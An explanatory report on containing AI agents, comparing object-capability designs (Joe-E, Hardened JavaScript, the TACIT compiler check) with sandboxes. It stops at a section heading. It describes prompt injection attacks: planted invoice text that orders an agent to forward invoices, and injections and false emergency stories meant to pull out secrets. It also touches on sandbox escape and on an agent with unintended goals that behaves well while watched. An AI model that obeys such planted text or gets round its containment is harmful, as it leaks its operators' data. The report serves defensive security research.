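# Limiting AI Agents by Leaving Capabilities Out or by Containing Them in Sandboxes

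## How an AI agent gets the power to act, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model takes in text and produces text that proposes an action, such as reading a file or sending an email. The other software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then proposes the next step. People now use agents for jobs such as writing code, managing calendars, controlling smart-home devices and trading shares, all of which an agent can do badly.

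Engineers can limit the damage in two ways. One is removal by construction, which means building the agent so that it has no way to name or invoke the dangerous operation. The other is containment, which means letting the agent run general programs inside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what those programs affect. Both ideas are decades older than language models, and engineers can combine them. But they fail in different ways and involve different tradeoffs, and understanding why requires being precise about where an agent's power comes from.

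### The loop

According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." A developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, with each tool's name and inputs. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the operation and sends everything back to the model with the result added at the end. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never the code behind it.

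OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the software offers the model: a planning tool, web search, any tools the user has connected from outside servers, and a shell. The shell matters most here because it runs whatever command the model writes, so on most computers the model can start any program the user could. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it writes the user a message, and often its main output is the edits it has already made to files on the user's machine.

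An AI agent gets its power to act from the software around the model. A model connected to nothing can only produce text for someone to read. Connected to a shell on a company's main server, the same model can erase the company's records. FAU's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a university teaching page, says that swapping this software, which engineers call the "harness", gives you "a different system".

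The other half of an agent's power to act comes from credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to outside services. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. To be useful, such an agent needs its owner's account logins, local files and keys to paid services. A valid login to a mail server doesn't show whether the owner or a model decided to send the message. It also matters who holds the credentials. NemoClaw, one of the four systems, keeps them where the agent cannot access them directly.

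Developers also write instructions telling the model what to avoid, but Pirch and colleagues do not count these as enforcement. The instructions are more text for the model to take into account, and later text can override them.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In writing about AI, a model's "capabilities" are usually the things it is skilled enough to do. This report calls those "abilities" and uses "capability" in the sense it has had in computer security since the 1960s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" whose holder may use the object that the ticket names. Heiser's *The seL4 Microkernel* (2025) describes it as a reference to an object, bundled with the rights to do particular things to it. Heiser warns that the Linux feature called "capabilities" is different and much weaker.

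An open file is an example of a reference that a program cannot forge. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay from Habitat Chronicles, describes a hypothetical word processor that starts with no access to anything. When the user picks a document, the operating system opens it and gives the program the open file. The program can now damage that document, but it cannot reach any other file or the internet, because it has no reference to them. Ordinary systems instead give the program the document's name, which can be forged because a program can make up any string of characters.

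Removing a capability therefore doesn't change what a model knows how to do. A model may know how to wire money and still be unable to do so if none of the tools it can call gives it access to a bank. Training a model to lack that knowledge is a separate task.

### Authority, and what enforces its limits

A program's permission covers what it may do directly, while its authority also covers what it can bring about through other programs. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that authority is the one to worry about. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, so Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Similarly, an agent with no email tool can still send email if it can write to a folder whose contents another program mails to customers every night.

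Most programs hold far more authority than they use. In 2003, Miller and Shapiro gave the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in a window and perhaps save a game, yet on ordinary systems can do everything its user is allowed to do, including read the user's mail. This is called ambient authority, which is power a program has merely because of whose account it runs in. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through, so nobody chooses which right to use. An agent's shell started from a developer's account with no further precautions can likewise do everything the developer is allowed to do.

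Two ways of copying a file on Unix show how little has to change. With the command `cp`, the user supplies two file names and the program must open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might have named. With `cat` and two redirection signs, the shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which produces the same copy. As Miller and Shapiro point out, `cat` also runs with all the user's authority on today's systems, but here it needs only the two open files, and the rest of its authority could be removed without breaking anything.

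The principle of least privilege is to take away whatever the job does not need. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary as restricting access "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks." Pirch and colleagues apply the principle to agents: a component that reports the weather should not see private email, and one that summarises text should not be able to send network requests without explicit authorisation. Miller and Shapiro note that nobody has settled whether the principle means least permission or least authority, which can differ widely, as Bob's case shows.

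Any limit depends on some code that enforces it. On an ordinary computer, that code is ultimately the operating system's kernel, which runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls the hardware directly. Other programs can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel. The code that must be correct for a limit to hold is called the trusted base, and its size matters because all large programs contain mistakes. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. seL4, a kernel built by Heiser's own group, has about ten thousand lines and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The comparison somewhat favors seL4, because it leaves file storage and networking to other programs, which someone still has to write. However, those programs run outside the kernel, so a fault in one need not bring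 down the rest of the system.

Such code also enforces sandboxes. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a restricted environment that blocks potentially malicious software from any system resource it isn't authorised to use. Sandboxes are usually containers or virtual machines. An escape happens when a program inside the sandbox reaches something the sandbox was meant to block. A simpler problem is that some of the agent's actions may never pass through the sandbox. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from external servers run outside the sandbox and have to provide their own protection.

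### One task, two designs

A company could build an agent to summarise its incoming invoices in two ways. In one design, the agent's only tool is a function that takes an invoice number and returns the text of that invoice. The function holds the login to the invoice store and never reveals it. In the other design, the agent has a command shell inside a sandbox, with the invoices in a folder. We can compare the designs by what each agent could do if it went wrong.

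| Possible harm | One function that returns invoice text | Shell inside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Write a false summary | Yes | Yes |
| Read invoices outside the task | Only those the function will return | Any in the folder |
| Change or delete invoices | No | The copies inside; the originals too, if the folder is a writable link to them |
| Send invoices to an outsider | Only by putting their contents in the summary | Yes, if the sandbox has a network connection |
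| Misuse a password or key | No | Any that someone left inside |
| Run a program that attacks the enclosure | No, it cannot run programs | Yes |
| Waste money or computing time | By calling the function over and over | Up to whatever limits the sandbox sets |

The middle column would be the same however hostile the model was, provided that the function and the software that interprets the model's requests are correct. Those two pieces of software are the trusted base of this design. If a programmer carelessly wrote the function so that it passed the model's text to a command line, the model would have the power that the design was meant to leave out.

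With the shell, the trusted base is everything that enforces the sandbox, often including the host machine's kernel. The agent's programs interact directly with that code and can probe it. Many of the harms in the right-hand column depend on what the sandbox contains and can reach. An engineer who gives it read-only copies, no network connection and no keys removes most of those harms by leaving powers out.

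A shell lets the agent handle invoices that arrive as scanned images or in a spreadsheet format nobody planned for. The agent can write a small program to convert them and another to check that the sums add up. The agent with one function can only report that it cannot read the file and wait for a developer to add a second function. Developers do add functions, and each one lengthens the middle column. An invoice agent with a tool for sending email, for example, can leak invoices whether or not it has a shell.

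Neither design addresses the first row. If someone in the accounts department pays whatever the summary lists as due, the agent has some authority over the company's money, in the same way that Bob got the file.

### Three sources of trouble

An agent may make a mistake, such as misreading a date or deleting a folder that it took for a temporary one. Such an agent isn't trying to get around its limits and will run into them only by accident, so even a crude sandbox helps a good deal. Long before AI agents existed, Miller and Shapiro pointed out that a program with less authority leaves its user less exposed "to its malice or bugs", and the user doesn't need to know in advance which of the two it will be.

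An agent may also follow a stranger's instructions because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in what the agent reads to redirect what it does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. Invoices can easily carry such text because outsiders write them. Below the list of goods, an invoice might include a sentence telling the agent to forward all the other invoices to an address the attacker controls. Security researchers call a program that has been manipulated into misusing its authority a confused deputy, a term that long predates language models. The attacker doesn't need to break the sandbox if the agent already has a power the attacker can use, so the table's row on sending invoices to outsiders matters more here than the one on attacking the sandbox.

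The remaining possibility is an agent that pursues a goal against its operator's wishes with no outsider involved, for instance because training gave it an aim that nobody intended. This is the hardest case for any limit, because such an agent could use all its ability to search for gaps, including ones its developers never thought of, and could behave well while someone was watching. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a completely untrusted component, reasoning that an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. They have in mind outsiders who manipulate the model, but the same rule applies here, because a limit that holds without the model's cooperation does not depend on why the model misbehaves. Only tests against very able models can show whether a given limit holds against them.

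AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a standard test of how agents handle injected text. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency or bank. The data the agent reads along the way contains an attacker's instruction, such as an order to send as much money as possible to another account. AgentDojo scores separately how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attack succeeds, since an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks. It checks the results by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, because the planted text could also mislead a language model acting as judge. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings.

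## The case for leaving powers out: object capabilities

A function that holds a login and returns only invoice text is a small example of an idea from the 1960s. Its supporters think a program should start with no power over anything outside itself and gain power only when another program passes it a reference to something. The program's powers then depend on which references programmers chose to pass to it, and an administrator no longer has to keep separate rules about who may do what.

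Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's history of capability machines. They described a hypothetical operating system, for computers that ran several jobs at once, in which each computation had a list of capabilities. This one mechanism handled sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects.

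Forty years later, Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) restated the idea for programming languages. An object here is a piece of code together with the references it holds, and it can affect another object only by sending a message along one of those references. Miller argues that ordinary object-oriented programming is already close to secure, because once a few features that good programmers seldom need are removed, the references they already pass around can provide all the access control.

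### How a program comes to hold a reference

Suppose a spell checker holds a reference to a file. Miller lists every way in which this could have come about:

- The spell checker already had the reference when the system started.
- The spell checker created the file. At that moment no other object has a reference to it.
- Another object created the spell checker and built the reference into it. That creator must already have had the reference.
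- Another object sent the spell checker a message containing the reference. The sender must already have had references to both the file and the spell checker.

We can draw each object as a dot and each reference as an arrow. A new object starts out connected to its creator. When an object passes on a reference in a message, it adds an arrow between two objects it already connected. Neither step can join two groups that had no path between them, so separate groups stay separate whatever the code inside them does. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If a single object connects two groups, a reviewer can determine what can pass between them by studying only that object.

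Automatic memory management depends on the same reasoning. When no chain of references leads from a running program to an object, the system can safely reuse the object's memory, because no code can reach the object again.

The rules do not protect plain data. As Miller points out, a program that can work out a number can have it, whether the number is 7 or someone's private key. A password held as text is also plain data, so the rules do not stop an AI agent that has one from copying it into a message.

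### File names and open files

Copying a file with `cp` and with `cat` shows how far ordinary systems are from object capabilities. Miller and Shapiro conclude that as long as `cp` receives file names instead of open files, as `cat` can, the least authority it needs to do its job is all of the user's authority over files, which even a more careful administrator couldn't reduce.

With `cat`, the shell looks up the file names before the program starts, just as most programming languages evaluate a function's arguments before calling it. The shell gives `cat` the open files, identified by numbers that are valid only within that process.

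Unix already has both styles, passing names and passing open files, though people usually describe only the first as its access control system. Miller and Shapiro say that capability systems differ from Unix mainly by getting rid of the first style. The second also needs to be somewhat stricter. Miller and colleagues class Unix's open files as nearly, but not quite, capabilities, because processes pass them to each other over a channel that ordinary permissions control.

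### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The best-known argument for capabilities is Hardy's story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The accident happened about eleven years before the paper, and Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

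The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. The code that wrote debugging output to the user's chosen file had been correct until the staff granted the licence. Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse only BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file.

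Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. That dealt with the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, which its programmers had no way to keep separate. The user supplied the file name, the licence gave the compiler permission to write to that file, and the operating system combined the two.

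With capabilities, the staff would give the compiler a reference to STAT when they installed it, and each user would pass in a reference to an output file. The compiler would write statistics through one reference and debugging output through the other, and would never handle a file name. To overwrite BILL, a user would have to pass in a reference that allowed writing to it. Most users would not have one, and anyone who did could destroy the records without the compiler's help.

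Miller and colleagues conclude that this common kind of confusion, in which someone names a resource they have no right to use, cannot occur when the name and the permission are the same thing. They do not claim that capabilities prevent every confused deputy. A program that collects many capabilities and tries each until one works is still vulnerable, and so is one whose programmer loses track of what each capability was for. The repaired compiler is safe because its code fixes which reference serves which purpose. An AI agent that holds an invoice reader and an email tool chooses between them each time, partly based on text that a stranger may have written. Hardy's repair helps such an agent only to the extent that another program decides which references it gets for each job.

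### Giving away less than the whole thing

A capability by itself gives its holder complete and permanent access to whatever it refers to. A programmer can limit this access by writing a small object that holds the real capability and forwards only some requests to it.

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) gives the example of a queue that programs can add items to and remove items from. The queue has a method that returns a second object, which can only add items. A program given this object can add its own items but can't see or remove those added by others. Programmers call such a partial view a facet. The queue's author can write it in a few lines, and Mettler and colleagues recommend doing so in advance, because people who have to write their own wrapper will often pass along the whole queue instead.

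Wrappers can also enforce rules that no operating system has built in. Another example from *Joe-E* is money in an online game. One object represents the power to mint a currency, and "purse" objects hold amounts of it. A purse accepts a transfer from another purse only after checking that the currencies match and that the other purse holds enough. A reviewer needs to read only two short pieces of the game's code to find out whether players could create money from nothing.

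In 1974, Redell described a wrapper that lets a giver take access back. In Miller's version, a short function creates two objects, a forwarder and a switch. The giver hands over the forwarder and keeps the switch. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes every message to the real object and returns the answer. Once the giver turns the switch off, the forwarder returns only an error. If the receiver has passed the forwarder to others, they lose access too.

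This fails if the real object includes a reference to itself in an answer, because the receiver then has a direct connection that the switch doesn't control. Miller's membrane fixes this by putting a forwarder around every reference that crosses it in either direction and connecting all the forwarders to one switch. Plain data crosses without a forwarder, since nobody can take back a number that someone has already read. Miller notes that the simplified membrane in the thesis is not yet efficient enough for practical use.

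### What a language has to exclude

Object capabilities don't work if code can bypass the references. Miller says a language must therefore prevent code from forging a reference, reading another object's private contents, or keeping changeable data in global variables. C++ fails because a program can turn any integer into a pointer, and Java fails because two objects that have no references to each other can still communicate through a global variable.

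Java has a further problem, which Miller calls "magic names". Someone who loads untrusted code into a running Java program can choose what most names in that code refer to, but some names always refer to built-in system classes, a few of which can do real harm. E, the language Miller's thesis presents, also has a few fixed names, such as `true` and `throw`. They give code no authority, and Miller considers them "mostly harmless", though still something to fix.

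Joe-E is a subset of Java. Its programs run on the standard Java system, but a checker first rejects any code that uses a forbidden feature. Mettler and colleagues explain what each of these features would allow:

| Java feature | What code could do with it | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Global ("static") variables | Share data or references with code it was never connected to | Only values that can never change |
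| Reflection, which lets a program examine objects while it runs | Ignore the "private" label and take the real capability out of a wrapper | That facility is unavailable |
| Native methods, written in another language | Anything, including forging references | Programs cannot define them |
| Finalizers, which run when the system reclaims memory | Rescue an object that its own constructor had rejected as invalid | Programs cannot define them |
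| Exceptions, which report errors | Carry a capability past the object that was supposed to keep it | Their contents can never change |
| Catching fatal errors | Use up memory on purpose, then exploit an object left half-updated | Not allowed |

Most of the work is in the libraries that come with the language. In ordinary Java, any code can create a file object from a name and then read or delete that file, so Joe-E leaves that operation out. It also leaves out the method that returns the directory above a file, because a program that received one file could use it to climb to the top of the disk and reach everything. A third operation opens a file inside a given directory, but if no directory is supplied, Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E replaces this operation with a wrapper that first checks that there is a directory. Mettler and colleagues call this sorting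 of the library "taming".

Users of an image viewer, for example, want to download plug-ins for new formats without trusting the people who wrote them. In Joe-E, the viewer's developer can require that a plug-in take in bytes, return a bitmap and keep nothing between calls. The worst a malicious plug-in can then do to the user's data is decode a picture wrongly. It can still run forever or fill the memory, because Joe-E doesn't limit computing time or storage. In this design, the description of a function's inputs also serves as a security policy, an idea that Scala's capture checking takes further.

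Hardened JavaScript is probably the most widely available version of these ideas. Its developers have proposed it to the committee that standardises JavaScript, and meanwhile they supply a library for existing JavaScript engines. *SES*, the library's documentation, describes it as a successor to the earlier Caja project. A program first calls `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that code can't tamper with them or communicate through them. It can then create compartments, each with its own global variables, and run other people's code inside them. A new compartment has no `fetch`, the function that makes network requests. It also lacks the clock and the random number generator, because programs could use those to communicate covertly. The compartment's creator can put any of them back. A third function, `harden`, freezes an object so that its owner can pass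 it to untrusted code. That code can still call the object's functions, and the functions can still change things.

According to *SES*, most existing JavaScript libraries work under these restrictions. Agoric, which runs smart contracts, and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, use the SES library to run third-party code and limit the damage from a compromised software package.

### The argument in steps

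The case for object capabilities rests on four premises.

1. Code can affect the world outside itself only through references it holds.
2. Code holds a reference only if it started with it, created the object, or received the reference from something that already had it.
3. The environment in which code starts contains nothing powerful.
4. Programmers can tell what each piece of code needs, and passing just that is not much more trouble than passing everything.

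If premises 1 to 3 are true, a piece of code can do only what its references allow, including anything other objects do at its request. This holds even if the code is buggy or malicious, and nobody has to read the code to know it. Premise 4 matters because the guarantee is of little use if programmers get tired and pass every reference.

The first three premises are about a particular language or operating system, and people can check them. If the system is small enough, they can prove them, as with seL4, an operating system kernel that applies the same rules. The fourth premise is about people, and there is less evidence for it. Miller and Shapiro report that in their experience large reductions in authority "mostly happen naturally". Hardy says capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because one mechanism replaced many.

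Mettler and colleagues are more cautious. They used Joe-E for a server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java, and converted a web-page parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E. The restrictions caused them no serious problem, but they expect most programmers would need training, or at least an expert to design the connections between modules. They also say most existing Java code will not pass the checker. All these reports come from people who built the systems they describe, and none compares programmers who used capabilities with programmers who didn't.

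### The objections

Some critics have said that capabilities only rearrange what ordinary systems already record. Permissions can be written as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, in which each cell shows what that program may do with that resource. An access control list is a column, stored with the resource, and a program's capabilities are a row, stored with the program, so both arrangements hold the same cells.

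Miller and colleagues accept that the table can describe both systems at any one moment, but it leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to things. A program that depends on access lists has to name each resource separately from the permission to use it, which is how Tymshare lost its billing records. The lists must also name everyone who might ask for access. Running programs come and go too quickly for anyone to list them, so administrators list user accounts instead, and every program a user starts gets the same power. Miller still points people to this comparison, most recently in an online discussion, *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026).

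Two other objections are that nobody can confine capabilities or revoke them. Both come from picturing a capability as a door key. People can copy a key and give it to anyone, and the door's owner can't collect all the copies. Miller and colleagues agree that the objections would hold if capabilities worked like keys, but deny that most capability systems work that way. In those systems, an object can pass a reference only to an object it already has a reference to.

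The most influential argument that capability systems cannot confine programs came from Boebert in 1984. Suppose a system has a secret level and an open level. A program at the secret level may read open files but must not write to them, because it could leak secrets. In Boebert's attack, a program at the open level stores its own write capability in an open file. The secret program reads the file, obtains the capability, and can then write secrets where anyone can see them.

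Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if capabilities are ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems store capabilities separately from data, so permission to read a file's data doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it, and the attack fails. Shapiro and Weber formally proved that systems with this separation can enforce confinement. Karger, one of the critics, had acknowledged in 1988 that KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy worked on, did confine programs.

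Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that their reply covers only a system's official channels, not covert ones such as signalling through the timing of operations. They also promise confinement only for programs that start inside the controlled environment, since a program that was already running may have connections nobody can see. Between computers on an open network, capabilities usually have to travel as bits, and Boebert is right about that case. Miller says that nothing, including capabilities, could stop one machine from sending another every secret it holds.

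To keep access revocable, the giver can hand over Redell's forwarder, which passes requests on to the real reference until the giver switches it off. The receiver still holds the capability after that, as critics correctly say, but it no longer works. The giver has to plan ahead, because a forwarder can't revoke a real reference they have already handed over. If the switch is on another computer, a network failure can also stop the "off" message from arriving. Miller suggests a switch that turns itself off after losing contact for a set time, which limits how long the unwanted access can last.

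Forwarders also complicate audits. After a break-in, a security officer may want to know everyone who had access to the compromised object. A list of those holding direct references will omit anyone who has access only through a forwarder, and those are the cases in which programmers were being careful. To complete the list, the officer has to find out what the forwarders do.

The one objection that still holds is that features such as reflection let code reach inside a wrapper and take what the wrapper was supposed to withhold. Leaving those features out would solve this in principle, but someone has to find all of them in a large language with an even larger library, and one mistake can be enough to make premise 3 false.

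Mettler and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach" and saying that they may have allowed something they shouldn't have. That had already happened with E, which also relies on a list of approved library methods. A security review of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser built with E, found several methods on the list that broke the rules.

Hardened JavaScript has had a similar failure. OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in versions before 1.12.0, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. On some web pages and in some browser extensions, code inside a compartment could see the outside program's variables, so developers of those pages could have exposed their data to a plug-in even if they had passed it nothing.

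## Agents whose programs are checked before they run

An agent can do damage by combining two references that look harmless separately. If its owner gives it one reference for reading the company's contracts and another for posting to a website, it can publish the contracts. Object capabilities determine which references a program holds. That is enough for an image plug-in that holds none, but when an agent needs both references, someone also has to check what its program does between reading and posting.

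*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT in which a compiler does this check. The agent writes a short Scala 3 program instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler works out which capabilities each part of the program can use. If any part could use one it shouldn't, none of the program runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

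Existing agents can connect to TACIT as they would to any other external tool, so the agent's own software doesn't have to be written in Scala. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code page, recommends switching off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools. Otherwise the agent could use those to bypass the compiler.

TACIT's designers assume that the model running the agent, the programs it writes and the text it reads could all be malicious. They trust the compiler, the software that runs accepted programs, and the library of functions those programs use to reach the outside world. Optionally, they also trust a second model that runs locally and is allowed to see secrets.

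### Capture sets

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value, such as an open file `f`. A function that takes text and writes it to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` means the function takes text, and `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The part in braces, called the capture set, lists the capabilities the function may use. The compiler can usually infer this set, so the programmer doesn't have to write it.

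A capture set is an upper bound. If the compiler is correct, the set includes every capability that the function could use. It may also include capabilities that the function never uses, so the compiler sometimes rejects harmless programs. A value with capture set *S* can go wherever the program allows capture set *S′*, as long as *S* is a subset of *S′*.

A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`. It can calculate with what it receives, but it can't write to a file, print or contact another computer. The rest of the program doesn't have to be pure.

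According to Odersky and colleagues, older capability languages such as Joe-E enforce their rules only while a program runs, so they cannot require that a function hold no capabilities. Tracking also makes capabilities less tedious to use, because programmers can let the compiler pass them along. The object-capability rules forbid keeping capabilities in global variables, but tracking makes this possible because any function that uses such a capability has it in its capture set.

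### Working on a secret without seeing it

When an agent's program reads a protected file, the library returns the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which the program can't open. The program can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper. Because `map` accepts only pure functions, the function can shorten a secret or count its letters but can't send it anywhere.

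If a program prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the real text, while the agent receives only the word "Classified" and some asterisks.

Summarising a contract takes a language model, so the library has a function called `chat` that gives wrapped text to the trusted local model and wraps the reply. The local model has no tools, so a sentence planted in the contract could spoil the summary but couldn't make the model send an email. The compiler can't confirm that the local model retains nothing from one contract to the next, so whoever sets up the model has to ensure that.

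The compiler accepts this program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize this contract:", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

The first line requests access to the folder `/data`, and that access lasts until the closing brace. Inside the braces, the program reads the contract, still wrapped, and passes it to the local model, which produces a wrapped summary. The summary is data and holds no capabilities, so it can leave the block. When the last line prints it, the user sees the summary, but the agent sees asterisks. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can run `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, again without seeing it.

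The compiler rejects the next program, a simplified version of one from the tests:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val key = readClassified("secret/github-key.txt")
  key.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

Here `map` requires a pure function, but the function in braces prints, so its capture set contains the printing capability. The compiler reports the mismatch and the program doesn't start, so it never reads the key.

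Another program in the tests used `map` in the same way to save protected text to a file in the secrets folder. This was probably harmless, but the compiler rejected it too, because the function captured an open file. The agent should have used the library's separate function for writing wrapped text to a protected file.

### Permissions that expire

A program might try to keep its file access after the block ends by returning something that still holds that access, such as a function that will read a file later. That function's capture set would include the file-system capability. The compiler rejects the program because a block's result can't depend on a capability that exists only inside the block. One program in the tests broke this rule by returning a list of file handles.

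Network access and permission to run other programs work the same way. The agent names the hosts or commands it wants, and the permission ends with the block. These limits help against mistakes, but a hostile agent could ask for more than it needs because it writes the request itself. Glama's *TACIT*, a directory site's copy of a newer version of the project page, lists settings that limit what an agent may request. Unless the operator changes these settings, the agent can access files only in the server's working folder, and the only limit on network access is the agent's own list of hosts.

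### What safe mode forbids

Full Scala has features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler, as reflection in Java lets code reach inside a wrapper. TACIT therefore limits agents to a subset called safe mode. Scala's *Safe Mode*, part of the language's reference documentation, sets out the restrictions:

- A program can't tell the compiler to treat a value as having another type without checking, because the new type might leave out capabilities the value holds.
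- It can't use the `caps.unsafe` module, whose features switch off parts of the tracking.
- It can't use `@unchecked` annotations, which suppress the compiler's checks.
- It can't use reflection.
- It can't turn off capture checking, which in safe mode also tracks changes to stored data.
- It can't use global objects, including most libraries, unless they are safe themselves.

TACIT also makes the compiler check for values that might be missing.

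Programs can still throw exceptions, and an error message could reveal a secret. Errors such as division by zero or running out of memory are too common for programmers to declare each one as a capability, so TACIT catches exceptions while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap.

The rule about global objects would block a lot of useful code, so a programmer can mark library code `@assumeSafe`. Safe programs can then call that code, and the compiler doesn't apply the restrictions inside it. In the Scala documentation's example, a mail function shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. Agents can call that function but not the ordinary mailer behind it. Safety depends on the programmer marking only code that is safe, which carries the same risk as Joe-E's taming of the Java library.

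In *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, Mazur announced safe mode as a new experimental feature. According to the earlier version of TACIT's project page, a separate checker searched programs for forbidden patterns of text, and the developers planned to switch to the compiler's own safe mode. According to the newer version, TACIT keeps the pattern checker and adds the compiler's safe mode through a setting that is on by default. A list of patterns is a weaker defence than a language rule, because the list's author has to think of every way to write something forbidden.

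### Testing whether secrets leak

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords for online services and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing the features in a public file or summarising a confidential incident report. They also wrote 10 prompt injections to plant in what the agent read. Some were requests for the secrets, written as notes in the code. Others used imitation system messages, claims that the secrets were only test data, or a finished Scala program for the agent to run. Pairing every task with every injection gave 120 trials.

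In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for secrets outright in five of them and used a false story in the other six, such as one about an administrator dealing with an emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
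|---|---|---|
| Leaks with the wrapper, of 131 trials | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks without it, of 120 injection trials | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks without it, of 11 malicious requests | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed with the wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without it | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of trials were secure for Sonnet and 91.6% for MiniMax. These totals understate the difference between the models, because most trials used injections that usually failed against both. When the user asked for the secrets, MiniMax revealed them 8 times out of 11.

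The perfect score with the wrapper is expected if the compiler and library work as designed, because the agent then never has a secret to reveal, even if someone fools it. The trials therefore mainly tested whether the software had mistakes that these attacks would expose. They are weaker evidence about attackers who study the compiler and look for a gap in its rules. Odersky and colleagues wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, for the kind of leak that TACIT is meant to stop, and set the 10 injections in advance.

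Sonnet unexpectedly completed more tasks with the wrapper than without it. Odersky and colleagues think their setup may explain this. Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and when it detected an injection, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing the task.

AgentDojo is a more independent test because other researchers wrote it. Odersky and colleagues converted its four simulated settings to TACIT without changing the tasks or attacks, and ran two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, through 963 attack trials each. Only one attack succeeded. An attacker had planted praise for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel a user wanted to book. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues reasonably call this a limitation of the scoring, since the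 user was allowed to read the reviews.

In these settings, most of the text that outsiders could write arrived wrapped, so the model writing the programs never read it. This may have mattered more than the rule about pure functions. The agents' instructions warned that actions inside a function passed to `map` would happen immediately, which suggests that programs could take some actions there. An agent paying a bill from a file has to do something like this, because it can't see the amount.

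TACIT's agents completed between 40% and 69% of AgentDojo's tasks, depending on the model and setting. Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, but the two systems' scores sometimes differ widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

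TACIT may lose some tasks because it hides errors that occur while a program handles wrapped data, since an error message might quote the secret. The program then seems to have worked, but the user gets an empty answer.

### Whether models can write the programs

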